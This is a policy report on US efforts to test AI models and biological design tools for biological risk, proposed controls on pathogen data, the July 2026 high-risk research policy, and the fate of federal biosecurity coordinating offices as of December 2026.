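By November 2026 the center had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on AI systems had stopped, according to the copy of that story on Head Topics. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or withhold findings on subjects such as bioweapons. Others think being closer to the president could bring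 the center more influence and money. Publishing at least a summary of each test would make it easier to see who is right.

The center has since released at least one document on methods, NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which it opened for public comment on November 24. "SI" is the new official term for AI. If developers measured uplift in the same way, their results would be easier to compare. But a shared method would not settle which biological harms they should test for, which in 2025 the Johns Hopkins center had asked governments to decide.

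### The June 2026 order covers hacking

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that asked agencies to design a way for developers to give the government early access to powerful models. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026). The order doesn't mention biology, although Biden's reporting duty had covered tests for biological weapons.

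Under the order, agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A model that was poor at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens would not count as a covered model.

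Many of the models that are best at hacking may also be the most capable in biology, because developers build them for general use. Agencies could therefore get early access to the models that matter most for biological risk. It is less clear whether they could use that access for biological tests, since the order allows for limits on how the government uses a model. Even with permission, they would struggle to fit a laboratory trial with novices into 30 days.

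The order binds the agencies that must carry it out, but not developers. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later one allowed 90 days for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The administration finished the voluntary framework by August 3, but the official who confirmed this in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* did not describe its contents. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes it as a test of hacking capabilities, which fits the order. The White House had not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials could have added biology to the framework, but the order did not call for it.

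### The September 2026 accord mentions biology

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies promise internal controls to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also promise a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work.

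These commitments give government agencies no role in testing. The outside auditor checks whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", which is different from testing what the model can do. If a company set out to monitor only a narrow list of pathogens and did so reliably, an auditor could approve its system even if the model gave excellent advice about a pathogen that wasn't on the list.

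According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also sets no single way of testing and no common government-appointed auditor, although the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. Two companies could therefore both keep their promises and still produce biological test results that can't be compared.

The accord is voluntary, and only six companies have signed it. Its text anticipates possible laws but, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), doesn't support passing them immediately. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed, but NIST had not announced testing agreements with either by May. CAISI's agreements are still the closest match to what the reports recommended, because they provide for government tests before release and include biology.

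### Who tests biological design tools?

No US agency has announced a program to test biological design tools regularly. In May 2026 NIST still described the center's work as concerning "commercial AI systems", the limit that had worried CSIS. The June order selects models by their hacking ability, which rules out nearly all design tools. The accord is about frontier models, and no university or research institute has signed it.

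Government scientists have done some related work. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had worked with the Department of Energy's Los Alamos National Laboratory to study how AI might be used in laboratories. An agency may also be testing design tools in secret, but that would be of limited use to the academics who build most of them, because they would not learn from the results before publishing.

The case for testing the tools has strengthened since CSIS made its request. In March 2025 the National Academies judged that design tools could not yet design a self-replicating pathogen. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have since used the Evo models to design complete virus genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria, according to Hindustan Times. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the researchers were experts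 with a laboratory, but their work went well beyond the simple structures the Academies had in mind.

This result also complicates CSIS's idea of using computing power and the amount of training data to decide which tools to test. In biology, a fairly small model with good specialist data can design new viruses or toxins. A cut-off based on size could miss such a model, so an agency would also have to consider the developer's data and the tool's purpose.

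### Should testing be mandatory?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in June 2026 for mandatory third-party testing, including of whether models can help with biological weapons, according to The Straits Times. Voluntary testing covers only developers who agree to it, and they can withdraw when a launch is late or a result looks embarrassing. A developer that is less careful than its rivals has the most to lose from testing and can refuse it. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring.

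Opponents can reply that biological tests are not good enough to decide whether a company may sell its product. Nobody knows what exam score should count as dangerous, and the 2025 laboratory trial showed that a model can seem knowledgeable yet give little practical help. This is a good argument against a legal pass mark, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to let testers in and to report what they find. Biden's order required roughly this kind of reporting, without making companies wait for approval.

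Voluntary testing also has advantages. CAISI gets unreleased models, often without their safeguards, and NIST says the agreements are flexible enough to keep up with rapid changes in AI. A company that trusted the testers less might give them only what the law required.

Officials could also misuse the power to vet models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that even the June order's provision on choosing trusted partners could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware notes that the Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a decision the company has challenged in court.

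That danger remains when testing is voluntary, especially if the rules are secret. On September 9, 28 organizations, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that some details may need to stay confidential, but argue that sharing the process with only the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could let big companies shape the rules. A law with published criteria and a right to appeal would give officials less room to punish a company than an unpublished arrangement does.

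The stronger case is for requiring the largest developers to provide access to their models and report results, without giving the government power to block a release on the basis of today's tests. This would keep most of the benefits of the present agreements while preventing developers from withdrawing. A bad result would still not stop a launch, so the public would depend on the developer or Congress to act on it.

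### Where each recommendation stands

Secrecy makes two of the outcomes hard to judge. CAISI may have assessed the whole process of making a weapon, for example, without saying so.

| Recommendation | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for biological risk before release | Carried out in part | Five developers have voluntary agreements, and biosecurity is a stated focus |
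| Use regulation or other incentives to spread testing | Reversed, then partly replaced | Biden's reporting duty ended in January 2025; voluntary agreements and the accord remain |
| Assess the whole process of making and using a weapon | Unknown | The government has not published enough about its biological tests |
| Keep a secret government set of biological questions | Unknown | The agreements allow classified testing, but the only new benchmark made public is on chemistry |
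| Tell developers which biological harms to test for | Not carried out | The accord mentions biosecurity without listing harms; the November draft is about measuring uplift |
| Test the most powerful biological design tools | Never taken up, as far as is public | No agency has announced a testing program |

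## What happened to proposed controls on biological data and design tools?

In early 2026, researchers published detailed plans for controlling the riskiest pathogen data and the AI tools that learn from it. The federal government has adopted none of these plans, and no federal rule appears to restrict pathogen data because of what an AI model could learn from it. The main federal policy on dangerous biological research, released in July 2026, leaves nearly all purely computational work unrestricted and calls for a group of agencies to monitor the field.

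### Why training data matters

A biological design tool learns the patterns in its training data. The genome model Evo 2 learned by predicting the next letter in DNA from many species. If developers leave viruses that infect people out of the training data, the model has little basis for predictions about those viruses.

Two developers chose to leave viral data out of training, and their results provide some evidence that doing so weakens a model's abilities with viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3, a protein-design model, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers removed viral proteins from the training data. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants). The model then did poorly at predicting the fitness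 of human viruses, meaning how well different variants function.

Some of the same researchers restored the missing data by fine-tuning Evo 2 (training the finished model further) on sequences from viruses that infect humans. They then measured its perplexity on other human viruses that they had held back. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next letter. Random guessing among the four letters of DNA scores 4, and perfect prediction scores 1. Fine-tuning lowered the score and made the model better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Predicting variants falls far short of designing a working virus, but it could help an attacker as well as a vaccine developer.

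The same experiment bears out CSIS's concern that other people can add excluded data back to a public model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a different problem with ESM3, which reconstructed known hazardous proteins in a large share of red-team attempts even though its developers had removed sequences of concern. However, the testers supplied part of each protein's sequence and structure, so they already knew a good deal about the targets.

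Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, concludes in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* that the availability and quality of data limit progress in biological models more than computing power does. The National Academies' *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) calls data the leading indicator of what these models will be able to do, and finds that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein structures. This scarcity is the best argument for data controls. Producing new measurements of dangerous viruses takes money, skill and a suitable laboratory, so the rules would apply to only a limited number of people.

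### Five levels of pathogen data

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. These are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | Data covered | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All biological data not listed below | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
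| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Proof of identity, hardware keys, hidden marks that trace leaks |
| 3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Variants from families with human pandemic potential that spread better, are more harmful or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Advance screening of users, and the closest monitoring |

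Most of the data at the upper three levels is functional data, which records what a virus or mutation does. According to the paper, this data matters most because cells and bodies are so complicated that a model would struggle to predict from a genome alone how easily a virus spreads.

For levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would run their code where the data is held instead of downloading the data, and staff or software would check any results before release. OpenSAFELY in England already gives researchers access to health records this way. An environment built for AI would also have to stop users from taking away a model trained on the most hazardous data, because the model could pose much of the same danger.

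Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and anyone could appeal. The rules would cover only new data, including data from privately funded scientists. If Congress were slow to act, the National Institutes of Health could issue a first version for its grantees.

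A shorter version, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* in February 2026. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues write only that an international group of that size, which met for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, endorsed data controls in general. The five levels are Bloomfield and colleagues' own attempt to design such controls.

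Neither Congress nor the National Institutes of Health appears to have taken a formal step toward the levels or the board, so the proposal belongs under "never taken up". It was only ten months old in December 2026, and most earlier expert reports had not asked for anything like it.

### Objections to data controls

One worry is that controls would slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a mostly favorable blog post from the University of Virginia, applies the levels to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on January 10, and within weeks laboratories were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work might have fallen under level 3 or 4, and even the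 genome would have been level 1 as the levels are written.

Bloomfield and his co-authors anticipated this and would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak, on the advice of expert panels. But in January 2020 nobody knew how serious the outbreak was, and the panel might not yet have met. The post therefore calls for an exception that takes effect quickly, without waiting for officials to deliberate. This flaw in the proposal seems fixable, since a rule could name a trigger in advance, such as a set number of human cases of an unfamiliar virus.

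Other critics think regulation is premature. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Axios in 2024 that governments first needed to understand what biological models can do. But in remarks carried by Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, the senior author of the *Science* article, said "we're constantly surprised" by how AI develops, so governments should prepare for the worst cases. Pannu's argument is stronger for new data, because an agency can relax a rule later but can't recall a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded. The agency would still have to decide which data to restrict, though, and Pannu and her co-authors describe their levels as hypotheses that still need testing.

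The most important of those hypotheses is that functional data matters more than sequences, but the paper itself notes that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If large models can learn enough that way, much of the dangerous data is already public, and rules limited to new data would come too late. The paper recommends testing this by training the same model with and without a particular dataset and comparing the results.

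Scientists also have reason to fear delay and bureaucracy. Committees at the National Institutes of Health that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and applicants have complained of arbitrary decisions that are hard to appeal. The proposed deadlines and appeals are meant to address these problems, but the deadlines will help only if there are enough staff to meet them. The *Science* article adds that governments should make sure the controls do not shut out researchers from poorer institutions and countries.

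The rules would restrict an estimated 1 percent of biological data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with Pannu. For a laboratory that studies human viruses, however, they could restrict most of the data it produces.

The lightest controls needn't burden researchers much. Users of GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, already register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Epoch AI found 38 recent models trained on GISAID data, so registration evidently hasn't stopped AI research, though it hasn't been shown to stop a determined attacker.

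Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their plan can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. A dataset posted in one country is available in all of them.

### Managed access to design tools

Managed access means giving people a tool or dataset only after checking their identity and purpose. NTI's 2023 report left open whether to limit access to design tools and how to recognize a legitimate user. Its first author, Carter, returned to both questions in January 2026 in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). Carter and Butchello consulted developers, funders and biosecurity specialists and proposed four levels of risk.

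Their plan depends on which parts of a tool a developer releases. The code describes how the model works, and the weights are the numbers set during training. Someone with both has the finished model and can change it, share it or remove any safeguards. Someone with the code and the training data can build an equivalent model, if they can afford the computing. A developer can instead keep everything on its own servers and let people send requests through an application programming interface, or API. The developer can then see how people use the tool and cut off anyone who misuses it.

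Carter and Butchello would have developers release only the lowest-risk tools in full. For the other three risk levels, users would have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter checks as the risk rises. Checks would be lighter for using a tool through an API than for downloading it. This is a sensible trade because more scientists, including those without a well-known employer, get access while the developer keeps some control. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which anyone can use online but only academic and other noncommercial users can download.

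An earlier report, NTI's *Developing guardrails for AI biodesign tools*, paired managed access with safeguards built into the tools. Built-in safeguards often depend on managed access, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

The 2026 framework is voluntary. Its recommendations are for funders, developers and the platforms that host tools, and they don't include legislation. Academic developers who manage access would have to pay for running servers and checking users, whereas posting a model online is nearly free and earns them credit from colleagues. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. Federal agencies fund much of this research and could make that offer, or make managed access a condition of grants, without waiting for Congress.

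### How many tools have safeguards?

Epoch AI has carried out the largest survey of this question. It searched academic databases for papers published since September 2024 that describe AI models in biology, and got about 34,000 results. It then used language models to screen the papers and extract details about each model, including any safeguards. The final database has 1,196 models, and staff reviewed 72 prominent ones by hand.

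Only 3.2 percent of the models had any documented safeguard, such as filtering dangerous output, restricting access or leaving hazardous sequences out of the training data. That figure is raised by the database's frontier language models, 95 percent of which had safeguards. Among the rest, the share was 1.4 percent, or fewer than 20 models. Developers had documented a risk assessment before release for 2.5 percent of all the models.

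The survey may have missed some models with safeguards, because staff checked every model that the software had marked as having them but not every model marked as having none. It also relied on published papers, which contain little about tools that drug companies keep private, and it counted safeguards without testing whether they work.

Many AI biological tools don't need safeguards. A model that predicts whether a small molecule will bind to a protein involved in cancer is of little use to someone trying to start a pandemic. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools for their Global Risk Index and rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (deserving individual follow-up). Some of the "Red" tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological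 Tools*.

The surveys suggest that regulation would be manageable. If a few dozen of the more than a thousand models account for most of the concern, a government would not need to regulate the rest. The list would need updating, and RAND is building a website to do this. Only trusted government users will have access to the more detailed assessments.

### Keeping genetic data safe and making data available

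The federal government has done more about two other aims that people often confuse with this one. The first is to keep Americans' genetic data from foreign adversaries, and the Justice Department and the National Institutes of Health both adopted rules to do so in 2025. These rules protect information about people but don't address what an American could do with data about a virus.

The two bills that members of the biotechnology commission helped introduce in September 2026 mainly serve this first aim. The Protecting Biological Data as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10568 and S. 5522) would put the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, in charge of coordinating security for "genetic data systems". According to National Law Review, these systems involve "genomic sequences and other sensitive biometric data", which suggests the sponsors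 were thinking of human data. The other bill (H.R. 10569 and S. 5502) would give the department 45 days to develop and carry out a plan for protecting biotechnology and biomanufacturing under the existing rules for critical infrastructure.

Both bills are about keeping intruders out. Even if their wording covered a database of virus genomes, better cybersecurity would not restrict access to data that its owners publish for anyone to download.

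The other aim is to make more biological data available for training AI, which the biotechnology commission and the AI Action Plan both urged. The administration took this further in November 2025 with the Genesis Mission, a program to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets, with biotechnology as one of its priorities. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Judd (2026) complains that American biological data is "highly siloed" and hard to combine.

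Data controls can be compatible with data sharing. Judd proposes managed access as part of a better system for using data, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect that sorting data into standard levels could improve its quality for legitimate AI research. An agency that builds a large shared database has to decide on formats, accounts and permissions anyway, so separating out the few hazardous datasets at that stage would be easier than adding controls later.

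### Research done only on computers

The remaining proposal was to oversee computational ("in silico") research before a design reaches the laboratory. Existing law does little to provide that oversight. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Federal Select Agent Program covers only the possession, use and transfer of certain agents and toxins. A computer file describing a virus therefore falls outside the program.

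In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy on dual-use research, meaning legitimate work that someone could misuse. The policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computational models that could help design a dangerous biological agent. President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research called for replacing the policy.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20 and was released on July 28. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for certain research abroad. Scientists whose work might count as dangerous gain-of-function research must get approval from an independent review body. Cobb (2026) writes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, while the new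 one is based on the potential consequences of the research. That approach should cover AI-designed organisms better, since a new design may not be on any list.

But the policy applies this test only when someone plans to make the organism. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". A university could therefore use federal money to train a model that predicts which mutations help influenza spread, and even to design a virus with those mutations on a computer.

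The 2026 screening policy applies controls at much the same point, when a digital design is turned into physical DNA. This spares a lot of useful computational biology from paperwork, and a digital design can't infect anyone. The policy works less well once scientists publish the design or the model, because the next user may have no federal grant and may buy DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen.

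The exception for "entities of concern" is about foreign countries. The policy would deny funding to a computational project carried out partly in a country of concern, but it has no specific rule against posting the finished model online, where people in that country could download it. Its closest thing to a restriction on data is that it instructs institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety and security of research, and it lets them decide what that covers.

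This is roughly the opposite of what Bloomfield and colleagues recommend. They criticize earlier policies for requiring scientists to judge whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", because people judge this differently. They want rules that name virus families and types of data. The new policy's test is whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favor tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would complicate the rules.

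The policy's main provision on AI directs OSTP to form an interagency group to follow developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* calls this group a new oversight body, which overstates the role the policy gives it. The policy gives agencies 90 days to set up the review body for experiments and 120 days to issue guidance, but sets no deadline for the AI group. It also doesn't specify who will sit on the group or require the group to report.

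The group also cannot restrict anything. If it concluded that some computational work had become too dangerous to fund, OSTP would have to rewrite the policy, and the next required review isn't due until July 2030.

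## Which federal coordinating offices were created, closed or never built?

OSTP must now form a group on AI and biology, which will have to bring together many agencies with little help. A White House office created for this kind of coordination opened in 2023 and had no staff two years later. In 2026 Congress broke up another coordinating office, in the Department of Homeland Security. The two new bodies the biotechnology commission asked for do not exist.

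### Many agencies and nobody in charge

Suppose testers at CAISI found that a new AI model could redesign a toxin so that screening software missed it. Another part of NIST would have to change the list of sequences of concern. The agencies that fund research would enforce the rule on buying DNA, the FBI would investigate suspicious buyers, and the health and agriculture departments would decide whether to regulate the toxin. None of these agencies could order the others to act faster or settle disputes among them.

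The sponsors of S. 3741, the U.S. Senate bill on mandatory screening, write that this division of authority leads to slow policymaking that "becomes outdated quickly". The biotechnology commission also complained that many of the responsible agencies treated biosecurity as peripheral. These problems may need different solutions. An office close to the president can settle disputes between departments, but making biosecurity somebody's main job requires an agency with its own staff and budget.

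### The pandemic office

The White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy ("the pandemic office") grew out of the response to COVID-19. Malone recalls in a personal newsletter post, *Congress Builds a Safety Net (Part 2)*, that one agency tracked the disease, another could declare an emergency and a third handled logistics, but no office was permanently responsible for coordinating them. Congress created the pandemic office to do this in the PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022. The president appoints its director, and the office must report to Congress every two years.

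On July 21, 2023, the White House named Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force major general and surgeon, as the first director of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. He had recently joined the National Security Council to run its work on global health security and biodefense. According to *White House launches Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, the office was to prepare for "known and unknown biological threats" that could cause a pandemic. That is broad enough to include a pathogen designed with AI.

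The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Much of their work went into a playbook for responding to outbreaks. Several former officials told NOTUS that the office had also been important in finishing policies on biological threats.

The office was coordinating the response to bird flu until Trump took office. Three people familiar with the situation then told CNN, in a story carried by Style Magazine, that the new administration had not staffed it. According to Daily Intake, the administration later chose a director, Gerald Parker, a veterinarian who had worked in the health, homeland security and defense departments. But Parker resigned, the last of Biden's staff left, and by mid-2025 the office was empty. Think Global Health reports that it had had no director since the inauguration, although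 other accounts name Parker as director.

The office stayed empty for about a year. In early July 2026, the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, to lead it. She was on loan from the health department, and NOTUS reported that she was the only person working there. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". The Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), however, reports two employees.

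Brenner may no longer have been running the pandemic office in December. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker from a health policy research organization, still listed her as director in mid-November, but CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* reports her appointment to a senior job at the FDA.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much planning the White House does without the office. In July, the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) requested records on pandemic planning, coordination between agencies and the director's role.

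### The National Security Council's staff

The National Security Council (NSC) advises the president on defense and foreign policy, and its staff coordinate federal agencies. Presidents largely organize that staff as they like, so biosecurity has no guaranteed place on it.

When the pandemic office was closing in 2025, its playbook went to the NSC. One former official believed the staff there had since consulted it but didn't know how closely they were following it. Another said the biological policy staff at the NSC and OSTP "keep turning over".

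In July 2026 Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. Former officials praised her and took her appointment as a sign that the White House wanted a stronger response to the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, for which her experience of the 2014 epidemic would be useful. Work on Ebola would leave her little time for DNA screening or AI.

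The White House told NOTUS that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were "together handling pandemic preparedness functions" with the agencies. Dividing the work this way is reasonable in principle, since a pandemic is both a foreign and a domestic problem, but each council has many other subjects to cover, and the national security adviser, Marco Rubio, is also secretary of state. The post of US coordinator for global health security was vacant in June 2026, according to KFF, and still vacant in November.

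### The Homeland Security weapons office

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, or "the weapons office", wrote the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 report on AI and weapons. Its job was to help prevent chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks inside the United States. A law dated December 21, 2018, during Trump's first term, fully established the office, according to the department's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. The new office combined two existing ones under an assistant secretary.

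The law authorized the WMD office at the Department of Homeland Security for only five years. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office’s salvation* (2023) reports that Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan told lawmakers that autumn about an "emotionally fraught" meeting with employees who expected to lose their jobs. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, held up a renewal, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. The office continued to operate despite the delay, with just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors.

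The Trump administration asked Congress to let it dismantle the office. Callahan, who had left government by then, argued against this in a piece for The Hill, *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, calling the team "small but vital". Congress sided with the administration in the department's spending act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on April 30, 2026.

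Most of the money survived. According to Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, the act distributed the weapons office's work as follows:

- The secretary's office received $57 million for assessing risks, planning how to detect weapons, and running a center that watches for biological threats.
- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) received most of the rest, including $84 million for a biological support program.
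- The department's science directorate took over research and development, with about $54 million.
- Customs and Border Protection took over large radiation detectors, with about $40 million for equipment and support.

Together with some smaller items, this comes to about $370 million, compared with $409 million for the whole office in fiscal year 2025. The biggest loss was therefore the single office led by a senior official. In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a post on a specialist security blog, Coyle (2026) reports that a civil service coordinator will oversee the dispersed work. He expects the work to lose much of its influence in the department without an assistant secretary. But he thinks some of the moves make sense, because border officers use the radiation detectors and FEMA already runs much of the department's training.

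The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes a new office in the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for strategy, risk analysis, biological surveillance and research. If Congress approved it, Homeland Security would again have a single office with many of the former weapons office's functions, though at a lower level. For now, it isn't clear who would update the 2024 report on AI.

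### How can an office required by law stand empty?

Congress can require the president to have an office, but the administration still has to staff it. The PREVENT Pandemics Act created the director's job and a duty to report, but as Malone describes the act, there is no obvious penalty if the administration ignores either one. Malone supports the office on conservative grounds and argues that letting it wither "is not conservative governance", but that political objection doesn't provide a legal remedy.

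Stricter rules on appointments might not help much either. The White House has a time limit for nominating people to jobs that need Senate approval, such as CDC director. Bloomberg Law's *CDC Left Without Director as White House Misses Key Deadline* (2026) reports that the administration let the 210-day limit pass in March 2026. A law professor told Bloomberg Law that missing the deadline would probably have little effect on the CDC's daily work.

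Congress has more power over money. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) describes several penalties in the same spending act that dismantled the weapons office. FEMA loses $100,000 for each day it is late in opening certain grants to applicants. If Homeland Security doesn't publish reports it owes Congress, it loses the power to move money between programs.

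Congress could try a similar penalty on the White House, but cutting the pandemic office's own budget would put little pressure on an administration that had left the office empty. Congress would have to cut money that the president's staff wanted to spend, and the bill would need either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Congress can also call hearings and demand documents, which will be easier for Democrats when they take over the committees in January 2027.

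A spending restriction gave Congress a say over the weapons office. Since fiscal year 2007, Homeland Security's spending acts have barred the department from spending its money on certain reorganizations without Congress's explicit approval. The administration therefore asked for an exception, and Congress decided where each program would go. The pandemic office emptied without a vote, as staff resigned and jobs went unfilled. On this evidence, a ban on spending to break up an office can protect it better than a law requiring the office to exist, though neither stops people from leaving.

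However, Coyle points out that the US Code still provides for the weapons office, led by an assistant secretary. He wants Congress to rewrite that section and tell the department what its new arrangement should achieve.

### The proposed biotechnology office

The biotechnology commission's chair, Senator Todd Young of Indiana, introduced a bill on April 9, 2025, to create the National Biotechnology Coordination Office that the commission had proposed. His lead cosponsor was Alex Padilla, a California Democrat who also sat on the commission. Young said the bill would "make federal agencies work together", according to Ripon Advance's *Young sponsors bipartisan National Biotechnology Initiative Act* (2025). The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *The National Biotechnology Initiative Act* (2025) lists Young's bill as S. 1387 and the House version as H.R. 2756.

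As of June, the bill's latest recorded action was a Senate health committee hearing on March 19, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025*. Representative Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, tried a faster route in June by offering the proposal as an amendment, apparently to the defense authorization act. It is unclear whether the House adopted it. The office did not exist in December, and the separate bills will lapse with this Congress.

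Under the amendment (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), the president would have 180 days to set up the office and appoint a director, who would be the president's main adviser on biotechnology. The director would lead a committee of eight agencies jointly with two of its members. After 20 years the office would shrink to a secretariat for the wider program.

Biosecurity would be only one of the office's functions, alongside research, data, product sales, easing regulation, training workers and helping the public understand biology. The office would develop biosecurity strategies, coordinate assessments of threats from research, and recommend ways to build security into agreements on access to biological data. It could not order a company to screen DNA or punish one that refused.

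The list of eight agencies also leaves out the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department, which includes the FBI. That omission is strange for an office meant to deal with threats, but makes more sense for one mainly concerned with economic competition. The director would also have less influence over budgets than the commission wanted, because the director could only advise the White House budget office on agencies' spending, not hold a joint post there.

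The new office could end up empty for the same reason as the pandemic office. The amendment sets deadlines for creating the new office and naming a director, but the relevant sections include no penalty for missing them.

### The proposed biosecurity agency

The commission's other proposal, a new body with power over biosecurity policy and DNA screening, has made less progress. S. 3741 comes closest to taking it up, but the bill would only have OSTP consider the idea while it reviews federal oversight and plans improvements.

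OSTP would have to start carrying out its plan within 90 days of finishing it, using existing government powers. It could merge some guidance or move some work, but creating a new agency with power over private companies would take another act of Congress. OSTP also has a stake in the study the bill assigns it, since such an agency might take over some of its work. Outside reviewers might be more willing to recommend a new agency.

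The five offices had reached these positions by early December 2026:

| Office | Legal basis | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic office | PREVENT Pandemics Act, 2022 | Opened in 2023; empty from mid-2025 to July 2026; very small since then |
| NSC biosecurity staff | The president's discretion | A director of bioresponse since July 2026; frequent turnover before that |
| Homeland Security weapons office | 2018 act, still in the US Code | Dismantled by Congress in April 2026, with its work spread across the department |
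| National Biotechnology Coordination Office | None yet | Stalled; bills introduced and one Senate hearing held |
| Single biosecurity agency | None yet | Not created; a pending bill would require a study |

### Who coordinated the 2026 policies?

Trump's May 2025 order made OSTP formally responsible for both the July policy on high-risk research and the November policy on DNA screening. OSTP was to work with the national security adviser and the relevant agencies. It is much less clear who settled disagreements between those agencies, or why the work took so long.

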